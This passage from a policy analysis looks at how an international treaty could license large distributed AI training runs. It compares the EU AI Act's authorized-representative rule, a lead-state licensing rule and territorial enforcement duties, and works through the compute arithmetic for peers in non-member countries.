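The European Union has a simpler way to deal with developers abroad. Article 54 of its AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorized representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, left this article unchanged.

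The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations. It must keep a copy of the documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can deal with the representative as well as or instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

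The open-source exemption probably covered Covenant-72B. But the Swiss foundation's model would be above the systemic-risk threshold, so the foundation would need a representative in the EU even if it gave the weights away.

All of this depends on an identified provider, because someone must sign the mandate, hand over the documentation and give an address. Under the definition in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, the representative must also have accepted the mandate, so an authority cannot assign the role to a local contributor. In a training run with no organizer, nobody could sign for the group. A peer might volunteer to be the representative, but would have no way to verify what the other peers had trained on.

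The requirement also depends on the provider wanting access to the European market. A company that sells its model has a good reason to comply, but a group that publishes weights for free loses little by ignoring it. If the provider breaks the rules, the most the representative can do is resign, which leaves the authority with no local contact.

A treaty could adapt the idea by requiring foreign coordinators to appoint a representative before training starts. It could also require the representative to hold a deposit and have the technical means to halt the run. If the representative resigned and was not replaced within a few days, the treaty could require the license to be suspended. The choice of country would matter more than in the EU, where the Commission enforces the rules on these models for the whole Union. Under a treaty without a central authority, a coordinator could look for the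 most lenient member country.

### One lead state for each project

Under a lead-state rule, one member would license the whole project and the others would accept its decision. The treaty should set an order of priority for choosing the lead, to avoid the gap in the Registration Convention. The lead could be the state where the coordinator has registered or, failing that, the state where the person directing the training lives. If both states were outside the treaty, it could be the state where the representative is. If members still disagreed after 30 days, an international body could choose the lead.

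The Swiss foundation would then deal with one authority, which would know the total computation and could set consistent conditions. The same arrangement would help Project Tapestry, whose partners would each see only their own part of a shared run. Coordinators might register wherever licenses were easiest to get. Common minimum standards would reduce that risk, as would a right for other members to object before training began.

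The rule would work for a permissionless run like Covenant-72B as long as the people in charge cooperated. Covenant AI's legal form was unclear, but it had a named founder, whose country of residence could have been the lead state. That state could have ordered the team to stop accepting updates. If the team had refused, or if someone else had started a new validator abroad, the lead state would have had no power over the peers in other countries.

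If a run had no organizer, the lead state could not be determined by where the organizer was registered or lived. The lead state could instead be the country with the most chips, but twelve countries would tie in the fourteen-country example, and in a real run the leading country might change every week.

A similar problem would arise if the foundation moved to a state outside the treaty and refused to appoint a representative. No member could then act as an effective lead, even with three-quarters of the chips on members' territory.

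### A duty on every state

The alternative is a territorial rule, under which each state must stop unlicensed contributions from its own territory, wherever the coordinator is. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues largely works this way. Each member must prevent forbidden development "within their borders and jurisdictions". A member that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it and report it to the treaty's technical body, which decides whether the run may resume.

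The draft's ban applies to those who "conduct training runs" above the limits, and the owner of one peer out of 24 could argue that contributing 4% of the computation is not conducting a run. A licensing treaty should instead forbid anyone from knowingly contributing to a run that needs a license but doesn't have one.

This rule suits permissionless runs better, because it doesn't require an organizer. But each state would have to know which machines on its territory were taking part, and a peer's records cover only its share of the work. Members would need a common register of licensed runs and a list of known unlicensed ones, so that a cloud company in Finland could check what its customer had joined. Even this may become less effective. Ansari warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

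Stopping the peers in member states might also only slow the run down. Suppose the nine members with peers disconnect all 18 of them on day 30, when the run has used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The six peers in the outside countries can still do 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The time they need to pass the treaty's threshold is

(10^25 − 7.2 × 10^24) / (6 × 10^22) ≈ 47 days

They would need 280 more days to finish the run, instead of 70. The delay could be shorter because, as Kryś and colleagues explain, a peer-to-peer network can reorganize itself and accept replacement machines when some drop out. If the members had kept their peers out from the start, the other six would have taken 167 days to reach the threshold. A member that signed the treaty but didn't enforce it would cause the same problem as a country that never joined.

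The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to non-members and require every member to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent forbidden development in non-member countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, or to North Korea, which left. They also note that Taiwan, which is not a party to the treaty, accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities under a separate agreement. They suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, which would matter a great deal because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

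### Combining the two rules

A treaty could combine the lead-state rule, which gives a cooperative project one authority to deal with, and the territorial rule, which gives member states some power over a project that refuses to cooperate. Each member state would forbid contributions to a training run above the threshold unless the lead state had licensed it, and that license would make contributions lawful in every member state.

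The lead state could also require licensed projects to accept peers only from member states and from countries that have agreed to inspections, as Taiwan has for its reactors. The Swiss foundation would lose six of its 24 peers until their governments agreed, so its run would take 133 days instead of 100. That seems a tolerable delay for a project that wants a license. The rule would also give researchers in the excluded countries a reason to argue for inspections.

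The condition would change permissionless training more fundamentally, because the coordinator would have to know which country each peer was in. An internet address is weak evidence of that, so the coordinator would need to see a rental contract or proof of where the machines were. Checking such documents before admitting anyone would make the run whitelisted.
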